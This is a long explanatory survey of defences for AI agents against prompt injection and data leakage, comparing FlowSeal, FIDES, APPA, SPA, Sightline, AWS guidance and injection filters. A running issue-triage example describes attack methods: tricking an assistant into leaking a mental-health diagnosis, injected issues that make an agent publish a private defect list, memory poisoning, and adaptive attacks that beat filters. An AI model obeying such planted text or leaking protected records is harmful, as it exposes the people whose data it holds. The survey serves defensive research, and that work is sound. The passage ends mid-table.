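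AgentDojo tests hidden instructions. In September 2026, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied leaks in which nobody injects anything and an outsider simply asks for help. In one of their scenarios, Jane's assistant knows about Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's ex-wife Emily wants the details. She tries three approaches:

- *A shared page.* Emily invites the assistant to fill in its section of a joint document, so the request looks like teamwork.
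- *A clean-up.* Emily lists true and false claims about Mark and asks the assistant to delete the errors. Whatever it leaves in place is true.
- *Two channels.* An email tells the assistant to reply only "completed", while a separate page asks it to write down the details.

Shim and colleagues ran 105 scenarios three times each, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the assistant and another model judging what had leaked. One existing defence, which adds a strict procedure for checking identity and consent to the assistant's instructions, had limited leaks to between 1.9 and 3.0 per cent of the sensitive items under earlier attacks. Under the new attacks, 52.2 per cent leaked through the shared page, 75.6 per cent through the clean-up and 43.8 per cent through the two channels. The procedure starts when the assistant recognises a request for information, and the new attacks don't look like requests for information.

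Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, uses ordinary code to track which protected records the assistant has read, and it intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the recipient is unfamiliar, a separate model compares the records with the proposed output and returns "safe" or "blocked". Leaks fell to 0.5, 2.3 and 2.2 per cent. The assistant completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9 per cent of the best alternative. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack leaked 34.7 per cent of items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal. In the main simulation, runs with FlowSeal took 37 per cent longer than runs with no defence.

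FlowSeal did worse when disclosure was the right outcome. When the record's owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal released 32.7 per cent of the items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent for the other defences tested. This was mainly because the assistant asked for consent less often.

The most useful result for judging FIDES comes from a variation in which the separate model blocked everything addressed to unfamiliar recipients, as a fixed label rule would. Leaks stayed low, at 1.3 per cent, but the assistant completed none of the harmless tasks. When the model let everything through, the assistant completed 79.4 per cent of them, and leaks rose to 24.9 per cent. Owners in this test ignored requests for consent, so the assistant might complete some of these tasks in practice even under the strict rule. Even so, nearly all the useful work depended on the model's judgement about what could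 safely leave. Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality holds only if that model makes no mistakes, and in the tests it sometimes missed paraphrases.

FlowSeal would let the triage agent post "Thanks, we'll look into it" after reading the defect list. It should block "We know about this crash", because the separate model has instructions to block anything that confirms a protected record. An owner would have to authorise that reply.

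Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, which contradicts Costa and colleagues' description of a policy engine in code. Whether FIDES would stop the clean-up attack probably depends on how the owner configures the delete tool. If the tool has a ceiling of public, the engine would refuse deletions on a shared page once the assistant had read Mark's records. If it has no ceiling, the attack would work in the same way as closing issues that aren't on the defect list. Shim and colleagues' study also excludes prompt injection, so its leak rates don't indicate how FlowSeal would handle the malicious issue.

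### Limits of the release

Microsoft's documentation still described FIDES as experimental in June 2026. The May announcement describes several weaknesses, and the most dangerous is probably the default for missing labels. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, FIDES treats them as trusted and public. If the label were missing on `read_file`, FIDES would treat the defect list as public, and the original leak would succeed even with every check switched on. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted and private would be safer, but it would block more legitimate work until developers had labelled everything. Microsoft has asked users whether untrusted should become the default.

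Having a server label data automatically makes a missing label less likely, but the labels rest on rough assumptions. GitHub's server for connecting agents can now mark content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. However, a private project can easily contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's email pasted into a file. Agent support is also partial. Microsoft says the experimental version in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or any other servers.

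An approval request shows the tool and the label that caused the refusal. Both are the same for the leak and for "We know about this crash," so a maintainer has to read the comment to tell them apart. Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams messaging service is more helpful because it lists the people who would gain access to the information.

Once the main model reads an untrusted item, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the item. A triage agent that handled 20 issues in one run without hiding them would stay restricted from the first issue to the last. Starting a new run for each issue stops the restriction from carrying over to the next issue, but each run still becomes restricted once the model reads its issue. This spread of restrictions is label creep, which later work has measured in multi-agent systems.

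Finer labels would help, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that it isn't clear what a label should attach to. Traditional systems label variables, files or whole programs. A model receives a stream of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and nothing in the stream shows which tokens belong under the same label. Developers can group them by message or by the website they came from. In Microsoft's sample, `read_issue` puts the title, body and author's name into one item with one label, so the name is treated as being as untrusted as the attacker's paragraph, even though GitHub supplied it. Separate labels would let the agent rely on the name, for example to recognise a maintainer, but only until the model read the name and the paragraph together. Whatever it wrote next would carry the labels of both.

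## A simulation of label spread in multi-agent systems, and proposed remedies

Label creep worsens the longer an agent runs, because its context window only gains restrictions. Splitting the work among several agents should slow it, since each agent has its own context and a label affects the others only after it reaches them. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a simulation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. They wanted to find out how much an owner can limit label creep by arranging the agents well, before needing declassification, an authorised decision to relax a label.

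### Agents as a graph

The simulation represents a system as a graph of agents, with links between those that can exchange messages. A task is a set of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and each call belongs to one agent. The simulation uses two labels, low and high sensitivity. An agent that calls a sensitive tool gets the high label and keeps it, as an agent with persistent memory would.

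Labels also spread through messages. If two agents have no direct link, a message between them takes the shortest route through other agents. Each agent on the way picks up the message's label and adds its own to the message. Nothing in the model can remove a label.

Gregory and colleagues measure the damage as a share of tool calls:

loss = (calls that introduce the high label or run under it) ÷ (all calls)

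Some of this loss is unavoidable, so they also calculate the excess loss. This is the loss in a given arrangement minus the loss for the same task when every pair of agents that needs to exchange results has a direct link.

Suppose the owner of the software project divides issue triage among four agents, and that the task has five calls:

1. The reader opens the issue.
2. The matcher receives the issue and opens the private defect list, the only sensitive tool.
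3. The logger receives the match and writes it to the triage log.
4. The reader looks up a public troubleshooting guide that fits the issue.
5. The replier receives the guide and posts a link to it.

With direct links, only calls 2 and 3 have the high label, so the loss is 2/5, or 40 per cent. In a star, every message goes through a coordinator. The coordinator picks up the high label when it carries the match to the logger, and passes it on when it carries the guide to the replier. The harmless comment then also runs under the high label, which raises the loss to 60 per cent. If one agent did everything, every call after the first would have the high label.

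The order of the calls also matters. If the replier posts its link before the match goes to the logger, the star does no worse than direct links. Call 1 must come first, so the remaining calls can happen in six different orders.

| Arrangement | Loss in the order above | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80% | 67% |
| Four agents in a star | 60% | 50% |
| Four agents with direct links | 40% | 40% |

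### What the simulation found

Gregory and colleagues ran the same calculation on 1,000 random tasks of 20 calls each, with five agents and 10 million simulated runs for each arrangement. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star, 4 for a hierarchy (a supervisor above two managers) and 3 for a ring. A mesh, in which every agent is linked to every other, had none. These differences are modest beside the loss that no arrangement can avoid, which includes 20 per cent from the four sensitive calls alone, plus any calls that depend on them.

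The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist. Across nine arrangements, the rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, so denser networks nearly always lost less. However, nine is a small sample, and five of the arrangements were single draws of a random network.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each new context is another place where a label can stay contained. But the number of links to monitor grows too, from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. In a star, it grows only from five to 20. As a compromise, Gregory and colleagues suggest a random network in which each possible link has a 30 per cent chance of existing, which they expect to need 70 per cent fewer links than a mesh. The five-agent network they drew this way had only 30 per cent fewer, because they redrew it until every agent was reachable, which favours dense networks.

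Grouping the sensitive tools on particular agents reduced the loss in every arrangement. The excess loss went up, but only because grouping helped direct links even more. An owner should be careful about grouping tools this way, because the simulation has no attackers. Giving the matcher both the defect list and the customer records would contain their labels, but anyone who hijacked the matcher would then have access to both.

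### Dense links and segmentation

More connections help in the simulation, even though segmentation usually means fewer, because a simulated link only ever carries results that the task needs. An extra link therefore spreads nothing new, and an agent in the middle no longer has to handle data unrelated to its own work. In a real system, a link can also carry an attacker's instructions, or messages like those that OpenAI's agents left each other in the package service.

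The two goals conflict less than the correlation suggests. Directly linking only the agents that need it produces the same loss as a full mesh, usually with far fewer links. For a predictable job like issue triage, the owner can work out these links in advance and forbid the rest, much as FINOS recommends with its matrix of permitted contacts. Extra links are mainly useful when nobody knows beforehand which agents will have to work together.

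The simulation used no language model, and the loss it measures is a proxy for failed work. The proxy can be too high. In the triage example, it counts reading the defect list, which FIDES would allow, and writing to a private log, which need not reveal anything to the public. An outsider would notice only if the comment were refused. The proxy can also be too low, because one refused call may ruin a whole task. Gregory and colleagues plan to test real workloads, but they conclude that good design can't prevent the loss by itself and that systems will need safe ways to declassify data.

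### APPA: continuing after a refusal

An agent can't get out of a label refusal by reading more, since further data can only make its label stricter. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for their own system and then work out what else could unblock the call. When their policy engine refuses a call, it sends the agent a list of the routes that the owner's policy leaves open:

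- *Complete a missing step.* Some rules require an earlier action, such as logging a legal clearance before sending out a contract. This route satisfies rules about order but does nothing about labels.
- *Get approval for one call.* A person, a fixed rule or another model approves the exact call, including its arguments. The approval covers nothing else, and the agent's label stays as it was.
- *Transform the data.* A trusted program removes the sensitive part, for instance by redacting names, and the result gets a looser label.
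- *Use a child branch.* A temporary copy of the agent reads the restricted data and returns a short answer.

The child branch inherits the parent's conversation and label. If it didn't inherit the label, an agent could remove a restriction by branching. The parent therefore has to branch before it reads the restricted data itself. It also fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as a yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a list. Free text isn't allowed. The engine then discards the child's conversation, but it can't undo anything the child did through its tools.

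For the triage agent, a child agent would read the issue and the defect list and return "yes", and the parent agent would post "We know about this crash." FIDES can do much the same with a quarantined model. Both approaches can produce wrong answers and leak small amounts of information about the list. The owner also has to declare in the policy that the answer counts as trusted and public, because checking the answer's form doesn't establish either.

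APPA checks the label a call would produce as well as the label the agent already has. One tool in the tests reads a confidential document and emails it in a single call. An engine that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call, because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked goals and data theft. They ran every task on three models, five times with ordinary instructions and five times with instructions that encouraged the model to obey whatever it read. No attack succeeded in the 720 runs with APPA. The table shows the other results as percentages.

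| Model | Instructions | Tasks completed, no defence | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | ordinary | 83.3 | 14.2 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | obedient | 85.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | ordinary | 87.5 | 13.3 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | obedient | 97.5 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | ordinary | 91.7 | 11.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | obedient | 95.0 | 40.0 | 76.7 |

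APPA completed between 64.2 and 76.7 per cent of the tasks, 14 to 28 percentage points lower than the undefended agents. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In the memory tasks, an answer from APPA counted only if the agent delivered it through the proper tool, and the scorer rejected some correct answers because they lacked an exact phrase. The 720 runs repeat 24 tasks, so they are weaker evidence of safety than 720 different attacks would be.

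The clearest evidence that recovery helps comes from Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that Kravchenko and colleagues designed around APPA's own mechanisms. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88 per cent of the runs. Without child branches it completed 56.5 per cent, and without the list of recovery routes it completed 35 per cent. Refusals were enough to stop every attack in all three versions, but most of APPA's usefulness depended on what the agent could do after a refusal.

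They also report that two configurations of FIDES completed only 36 to 46 per cent of these tasks and let 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks succeed. These results are weak evidence about FIDES in general, because the policies they wrote for it left out several of the rules that the scenarios test, such as sending a release code only once.

### SPA: labels that last from one request to the next

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and remember the details. An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay it. The attack can succeed even if the invoice contains no instructions, because the agent only has to use the stored number.

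SPA calls its planning model once for each request, before any tool runs. The model writes a complete plan in a small programming language, including any branches and loops. A checker then works out the label of every value in the plan. An action inside a branch takes on the label of the branch's condition, so a plan to close an issue only if it isn't on the private defect list would count as a flow of private data. If any tool call would break the policy, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the model try again, since an attacker could use repeated attempts to find a plan that passes.

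After a successful run, SPA stores each result with its label and a description. The planning model later sees only the description. The false account number would still be labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so a payment tool that requires trusted input would refuse it. Storing the labels would also fix a weakness in Microsoft's sample code for the triage agent, which marks the triage log as trusted even if it contains an attacker's text.

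SPA has a major drawback. Girrens and Wang tested it on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano. They then split each task into two to five successive requests to make a new benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ. The table gives the averages in per cent, with completion rates for runs without an attack.

| | Tasks completed, no label checks | Tasks completed, label checks | Attacks succeeded, no label checks | Attacks succeeded, label checks |
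|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0 | 29.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5 | 35.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

On AgentDojo, the checker rejected about 53 per cent of the plans, usually because an action with consequences depended on data from an untrusted tool. Issue triage has the same structure, so SPA would reject a plan to compare an issue with the defect list and reply if they match, and would do so before the agent opened the issue.

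Storing results worked well. With the checks on, later requests retrieved the right stored result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where one existed. The safety benefit of hiding the stored values from the planning model is less clear. When Girrens and Wang let the model read them, with no label checks, only 0.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that AgentDojo's attacks were written for single requests and so hardly test the danger of exposing stored values.

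SPA therefore keeps labels accurate over time but does little to limit label creep. Girrens and Wang suggest separate labels for each field, different trust requirements for different arguments of a tool, and narrow exceptions after an explicit check.

### Sightline: estimating which inputs mattered

All the systems described so far assume that everything a model reads may affect what it writes. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to estimate that effect instead of assuming it. They looked at calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output.

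Their method uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A standard model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Sightline measures how strongly each head attends to each input while the model writes its output. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But the amount of attention an input receives doesn't show how much it affects the output. An input can receive heavy attention and go unused, or receive very little and still decide the answer.

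Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and gives each input a score. A threshold then determines which labels to drop. To set it, Xu and colleagues take one input that did affect the output from each of *n* groups of programs and sort their scores. If they want to miss at most a share α of such inputs, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

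*k* = ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋

With 1,000 groups and α = 1 per cent, *k* is 10. Sightline drops the label of any input that scores below the tenth-lowest example. The calculation adds 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. If a company doesn't reveal its model's attention, Sightline can instead use the attention of an open model run on the same text and output.

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 120 tool-call steps from an AgentDojo agent under attack, running on the small model Qwen3-8B. With α at 5 per cent, Sightline removed 50.0 per cent of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3 per cent for the next-best method. A policy that refused consequential calls with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even with a true failure rate of 8 per cent, the policy would stop all 34 calls about one time in 17.

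The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. An attacker has an incentive to write something that doesn't resemble them. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each malicious issue had an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its label, ten issues would give the attacker a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. An owner might accept that risk for a routine notice but probably not for unpatched security holes.

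On the triage project, Sightline could help remove the private label from the reply "Thanks, we'll look into it." The agent may have read the defect list first, but the list didn't affect the text. "We know about this crash" does depend on the list, so even a perfect estimate of the list's influence would keep the label, and somebody would still have to authorise the comment.

### AgentDojo and newer models

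Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their tests because they think it no longer tests frontier models well. An undefended agent running GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 runs in the office setting, or in 60 more runs with five types of attack. They put the rate for GPT-4o at 31 per cent. If a model ignores the attacks anyway, a defence that does nothing will get a perfect score. They also object that AgentDojo tasks end soon after the agent reads the untrusted data. No later step depends on whether the agent's context is still clean, so the benchmark can't reward a system for recovering.

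The objection about recovery seems right for APPA, which is meant to keep later steps possible. The evidence on attacks is narrower because it comes from one model and mostly from one of the benchmark's four settings, and a model that resists a fixed set of old attack texts may still follow new ones. SPA's low attack rates without label checks could be further support, but they could equally result from its design, in which the planning model never sees the injected text.

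Weaker models still fail on AgentDojo, as the Qwen3-8B agent in Sightline's test did, and this matters because an owner may well choose a cheap model to sort issues. The benchmark also still measures how much a defence reduces task completion. SPA's fall from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent of tasks completed is informative even though there were almost no attacks left to stop. The criticism about attacks largely does not apply to the FIDES results, because GPT-4o carried out many of the injections when it had no defence.

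## AWS and SANS guidance on which data an agent may retrieve and keep

Labels limit what an agent can do with data it has already read. Records the agent never receives need no labels, so an owner can save a lot of trouble by first deciding which records the agent should receive.

In 2026, Gee Rittenhouse, who leads agentic security at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote a guide to agent security with three AWS specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they want software to limit each query to what the user may see and to filter the results before they reach the model's context window. A person who can't open a record in the ordinary application shouldn't be able to get it through an agent either.

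Some developers instead tell the model in its instructions which records each user may see. Rittenhouse and Johnson reject this because people can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. "The model is never the control," they write. Limits at retrieval also work from the first day, whereas Rittenhouse and Johnson advise collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the software that detects anomalies.

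AWS has a commercial interest in the subject. Its announcement of the guide, *Agentic security*, recommends AWS monitoring products, and the SANS Institute lists AWS as the sponsor of the matching session at its event. But a company can follow the retrieval rule without buying anything from AWS, because the rule relies on the permissions the company already uses.

### One request from a salesperson

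AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an agent that both Sales and Finance use to look up customer information. When a salesperson asks for the fourth-quarter sales pipeline, the request goes through five steps:

1. The salesperson logs in, and the login service issues signed tokens that say who she is and that she works in Sales.
2. The runtime checks the signature, the expiry time and the department before any of the agent's code runs. It turns away anyone outside the two departments.
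3. The agent has no database access of its own. It passes the salesperson's token to an AWS service, which checks the token and returns credentials that carry the tag "Sales" and expire after 15 minutes.
4. The agent queries the database with these credentials. AWS's permission system compares the tag with the part of the table that the agent wants, and would refuse a request for Finance records.
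5. The sales records enter the context window, and the model writes an answer.

The tag comes from the signed token, so an injected instruction can't change it to "Finance". Under the agent's credentials, the salesperson's department determines which records the agent can reach, and the role the company wrote for the agent determines what it can do with them. In AWS's sample, the role only allows reading, so the agent can't edit contracts for the salesperson even if she may edit them herself in the ordinary application.

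AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns against letting an agent take over the user's role. The agent would then have all the user's permissions for the whole session, and the log would no longer show whether the user or the agent had acted. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends a token that identifies both, like the one in Podala Narasimha's architecture. A service can then decide what to allow based on the user's identity and log the action under the agent's.

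AWS's protection is weaker for documents than for the database. Each document has a department tag, and the agent's code adds a department filter to every search, because AWS's permission system can't check that filter. Prompt injection alone shouldn't remove the filter, since the model doesn't write it, but a bug in the code could, and so could an attacker who ran code inside the agent. AWS acknowledges the weakness and suggests a separate document store for each department where stricter isolation is needed. Its conclusion that unauthorised access is "still blocked" when an agent misbehaves is therefore true of the database but not of a shared document store.

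Some older systems can't check the rights of individual users. In its prescriptive guidance on data, AWS recommends placing a broker, a program with fixed rules, between the agent and such systems. The same guidance covers fine-tuning, which is further training of a model on a company's own examples. The model doesn't retrieve these examples when it answers, so there is no retrieval step at which to check a user's rights. Anyone who can use the model might be able to extract what it learned, and AWS notes that some organisations may prefer to keep sensitive data out of fine-tuning.

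Logging creates a second copy of much of this data. Rittenhouse and Johnson want the system to save every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision. These logs will contain the retrieved records, so the company should restrict access to them as carefully as it restricts access to the database. AWS warns that once personal data is in a log, every access to the log becomes a data protection concern.

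The logs also have to show who did what. For systems with several agents, AWS recommends including the agent's identifier in session names. Its sample code for the sales request names every session `agent-user-session`, which identifies neither the agent nor the salesperson. An investigator would have to find both in other log entries.

### The same request with record counts

Imagine the company has 50,000 customer records. The salesperson may open 1,200 of them, including 300 contracts. The agent answers questions about contracts, and its role covers all 8,000 contracts in the company.

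| Rights the agent uses | Records a hijacked run can reach |
|---|---|
| A service account for the whole database | 50,000 |
| The agent's role alone | 8,000 |
| The salesperson's rights alone | 1,200 |
| Only what both may read | 300 |

A developer who uses the service account would normally add a filter to each query so that the salesperson sees only her 300 contracts. AWS calls this a single point of failure, because one bug in the filter exposes all 50,000 records. Developers can also give an agent broad access by accident. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's starter toolkit for agents automatically created roles with broad privileges across a customer's account.

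The overlap limits the damage from one run, but an attack can involve many runs. If a malicious document reaches ten salespeople who each have 300 different contracts, it could expose 3,000. The agent's role caps the total at 8,000, however many salespeople open the document. A company therefore shouldn't give the agent a broad role on the assumption that users' rights will always narrow it.

The overlap also includes any mistakes in the existing permissions. If somebody once gave all of Sales access to a few confidential contracts, most salespeople may never have noticed them, but an agent that searches everything they are allowed to read will find them. AWS advises companies to keep their data governance and permission systems consistent, but somebody in the company must still decide who should see each contract.

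### Memory after retrieval

Saving data to an agent's memory can bypass the access check made at retrieval. The database checks a salesperson's rights when the agent fetches a contract, but if the agent saves a summary, later readers need to pass only the memory's checks. In a shared memory, a reader could be somebody in Finance. Even if the memory is private, a salesperson who moves to Finance loses access to the contract but keeps the summary. To prevent this, the company could store the contract's number with the summary and have the database check her rights again before the agent uses the summary.

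AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing memory into areas by session, user, tenant (a customer organisation), agent or group, depending on the work. One user's preferences might be stored at `/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences`, where the software replaces `{actorId}` with the user's identifier at each call. A separate area for each session keeps one task from influencing the next. AWS also accepts shared areas, such as one for product information that every support agent needs, as long as someone has created them deliberately and decided who may use them.

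A permission policy on an agent's role limits which areas of memory the agent can reach. But an agent that serves 500 people needs access to all 500 of their areas, so its role can't keep their data apart. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced on 28 August that a gateway in front of the memory now compares the caller's signed token with the requested area, so companies no longer have to write this check themselves. The gateway can only check requests that go through it, so a company that adopts it should also remove the agent's direct access to the memory.

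Separating memories doesn't show whether they are true. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* describes four ways text can enter an agent's memory: from users, tool results, other agents, and consolidation, in which software merges or summarises older memories. AWS recommends that companies check all four and hold doubtful entries for human review, along with a record of the agent, session, time and source.

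Microsoft's guidance on agent memory goes further, recommending that every entry, doubtful or not, record the source, identity, time and model version. This is more useful after an attack, because the entries that did the damage are the ones that looked harmless when the agent saved them. AWS also suggests signing sensitive entries and checking the signature whenever an agent reads them. The check shows whether somebody changed an entry after it was signed, but a false entry that arrived by the normal route will also have a valid signature.

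### Deleting a conversation and everything drawn from it

AWS's memory service first stores a conversation as raw events. As AWS explains, software then works in the background to extract long-term records from these events and merge them with existing ones. A customer who asks the company to delete one conversation may therefore be asking it to find several copies:

| Copy | How it disappears |
|---|---|
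| Raw event | Expires after a period the company sets, or the company deletes it |
| Long-term record | The company deletes it with a separate command |
| Outdated long-term record | AWS's consolidation process marks it invalid but keeps it for investigators |
| Log entry | The company's retention period for logs ends |
| Unalterable backup | The lock on the backup ends |

Events can be set to expire after 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Memory*. Deleting an event early doesn't affect long-term records that the software has already extracted from it, according to the AWS tool description reproduced in PolicyLayer's *memory_delete_event*. A separate command, described in AWS's *Delete memory records*, deletes those records. Similarly, in Anthropic's memory service for agents, deleting a memory leaves its earlier versions in place for a retention period, unless the customer deletes the whole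 store.

Merged summaries are probably the hardest copies to deal with. If one record summarises complaints from ten customers, the company can't just cut out one customer's part. It has to delete the summary and build a new one from the other nine conversations, which is impossible if the raw events have expired. Short retention generally protects privacy but makes such partial deletion harder. The company also can't find the summary unless the software recorded which conversations went into it. Microsoft recommends tracking where each memory has spread and letting users delete memories one at a time or in bulk.

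Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend unalterable backups in storage that the agent's credentials can't reach. A good copy would then survive if a hijacked agent deleted or corrupted the live records. But the company also couldn't remove a customer's data from a backup while it was locked, so it would need to choose a lock period compatible with its promises about deletion and any legal right to erasure. After restoring a backup, it would also have to repeat every deletion made since the backup was taken. Microsoft mentions a related conflict between keeping detailed logs and keeping as little personal data as possible.

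The guidance is much more specific about access than about deletion. Rittenhouse and Johnson say where to check a user's rights and where to put logs and backups, and AWS's documentation explains how to separate memories and check what enters them. For retention, AWS provides the expiry setting and tells companies to match it to their own requirements, but it doesn't recommend a number of days. Companies also have to decide whether a summary counts as a copy of a conversation, and who can order its deletion. In AWS's *Appendix A*, which lists its best practices for agents, the three security practices for memory cover isolation, input checks and the spread of false information. The practice whose title comes closest to deletion is about managing the "lifecycle" of stored data, and it is listed under cost.

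### The issue-triage agent with a maintainer's rights

Suppose a maintainer of the software project starts the triage agent and asks it to handle the attacker's issue. The agent works with the maintainer's identity. The maintainer is allowed to read the defect list and the agent's role must include it, so the list is within the overlap and `read_file` succeeds. The maintainer is also allowed to comment on issues, so `post_comment` succeeds too. The agent has then followed the attacker's paragraph using the maintainer's rights and made the list public.

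In AWS's sales example, the same person requests the records and receives the answer, so checking her rights is enough. In issue triage, a maintainer makes the request but the public receives the answer. The check at retrieval establishes only that the maintainer may see the list. Keeping the list from the public requires another check when the agent tries to post, such as the one FIDES makes with its confidentiality labels.

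If every new issue starts the agent automatically, AWS has it work under its own identity alone, so no user's rights narrow the search.

Rittenhouse and Johnson's advice not to combine sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication in one component would help more. Splitting the triage agent into a matching agent and a replying agent would follow this advice but still allow the slow yes-or-no leak. AWS's security advice for assistants applies a stricter test, in which untrusted content and the ability to take a consequential action are enough to create a risk. The replying agent fails that test because an attacker could still make it post a link to malware.

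An attack can also persist in the agent's memory. The agent might save a false claim from the malicious issue that maintainers want the complete defect list in every reply. If the project divides memory by maintainer, the agent could act on that claim the next time the same maintainer asks about a harmless issue. Dividing memory by issue would confine the claim to the attacker's own issue, but the agent would then have to rely on the triage log to recognise duplicates. The project would need to check new log entries just as carefully, since the same false claim could end up there.

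## Filters, model training, capability limits and human approval compared

Filters and special training try to stop an attacker from misleading the model, while segmentation and flow control limit what happens if the attacker succeeds. An owner can also take capabilities away from the agent, check each tool call against rules, have a person approve actions, or monitor the whole run for signs of an attack.

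### Injection filters and trained resistance

An injection filter is usually a small model that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an order to the agent. Resistance training teaches the main model to ignore such orders. Both approaches are easy to add because they don't change the agent's tools. Both also rely on future attacks resembling the examples their developers collected.

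*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's own rules. Most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and learned from failed attempts. For most of the defences, more than 90 per cent of the attacks then succeeded. The table shows five of the defences against prompt injection.

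| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Checks text with a separate classifier | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 95% |

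MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time before Nasr and colleagues used its published design. In a competition they ran with more than 500 people, participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

These are worst-case figures because the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score, whereas a stranger who files an issue sees only the agent's reply. But the stranger could test attacks on a private copy of any filter that is free to download. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one limited layer of defence, because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

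A filter's main drawback is false alarms. In Nakibly and Babo's census, about one GitHub item in 3.3 million contained a hidden attack. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless items would raise about 33,000 false alarms for each hidden attack. A less sensitive filter would miss more attacks, and the attacker's paragraph in the triage example already reads much like an ordinary request.

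### Current models

Newer models resist injections much better. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded roughly 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second rate is more relevant to a public issue tracker, where an attacker can keep filing issues and needs only one success.

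The difference between one attempt and many can be much larger. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a different test, which used coding tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after 100.

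The most recent comparison is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call in place of the user, and other checks scan tool results for injections. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each on versions available in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attacks succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent safeguard and 19.03 per cent with full access.

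The Claude models did almost as well without auto mode, with attacks succeeding 0.09 per cent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the test mostly measured the models and could show little of what auto mode adds. The attacks were also tuned to Claude Opus 4.7 and did not adapt to the models under test. With only 72 scenarios, the test would find no successful ones about one time in 19 even if 4 per cent of all such scenarios worked.

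### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Capability limits don't depend on recognising an attack. In June 2025, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* warned users never to combine three capabilities in one agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, builds on Willison's idea but sets different limits.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
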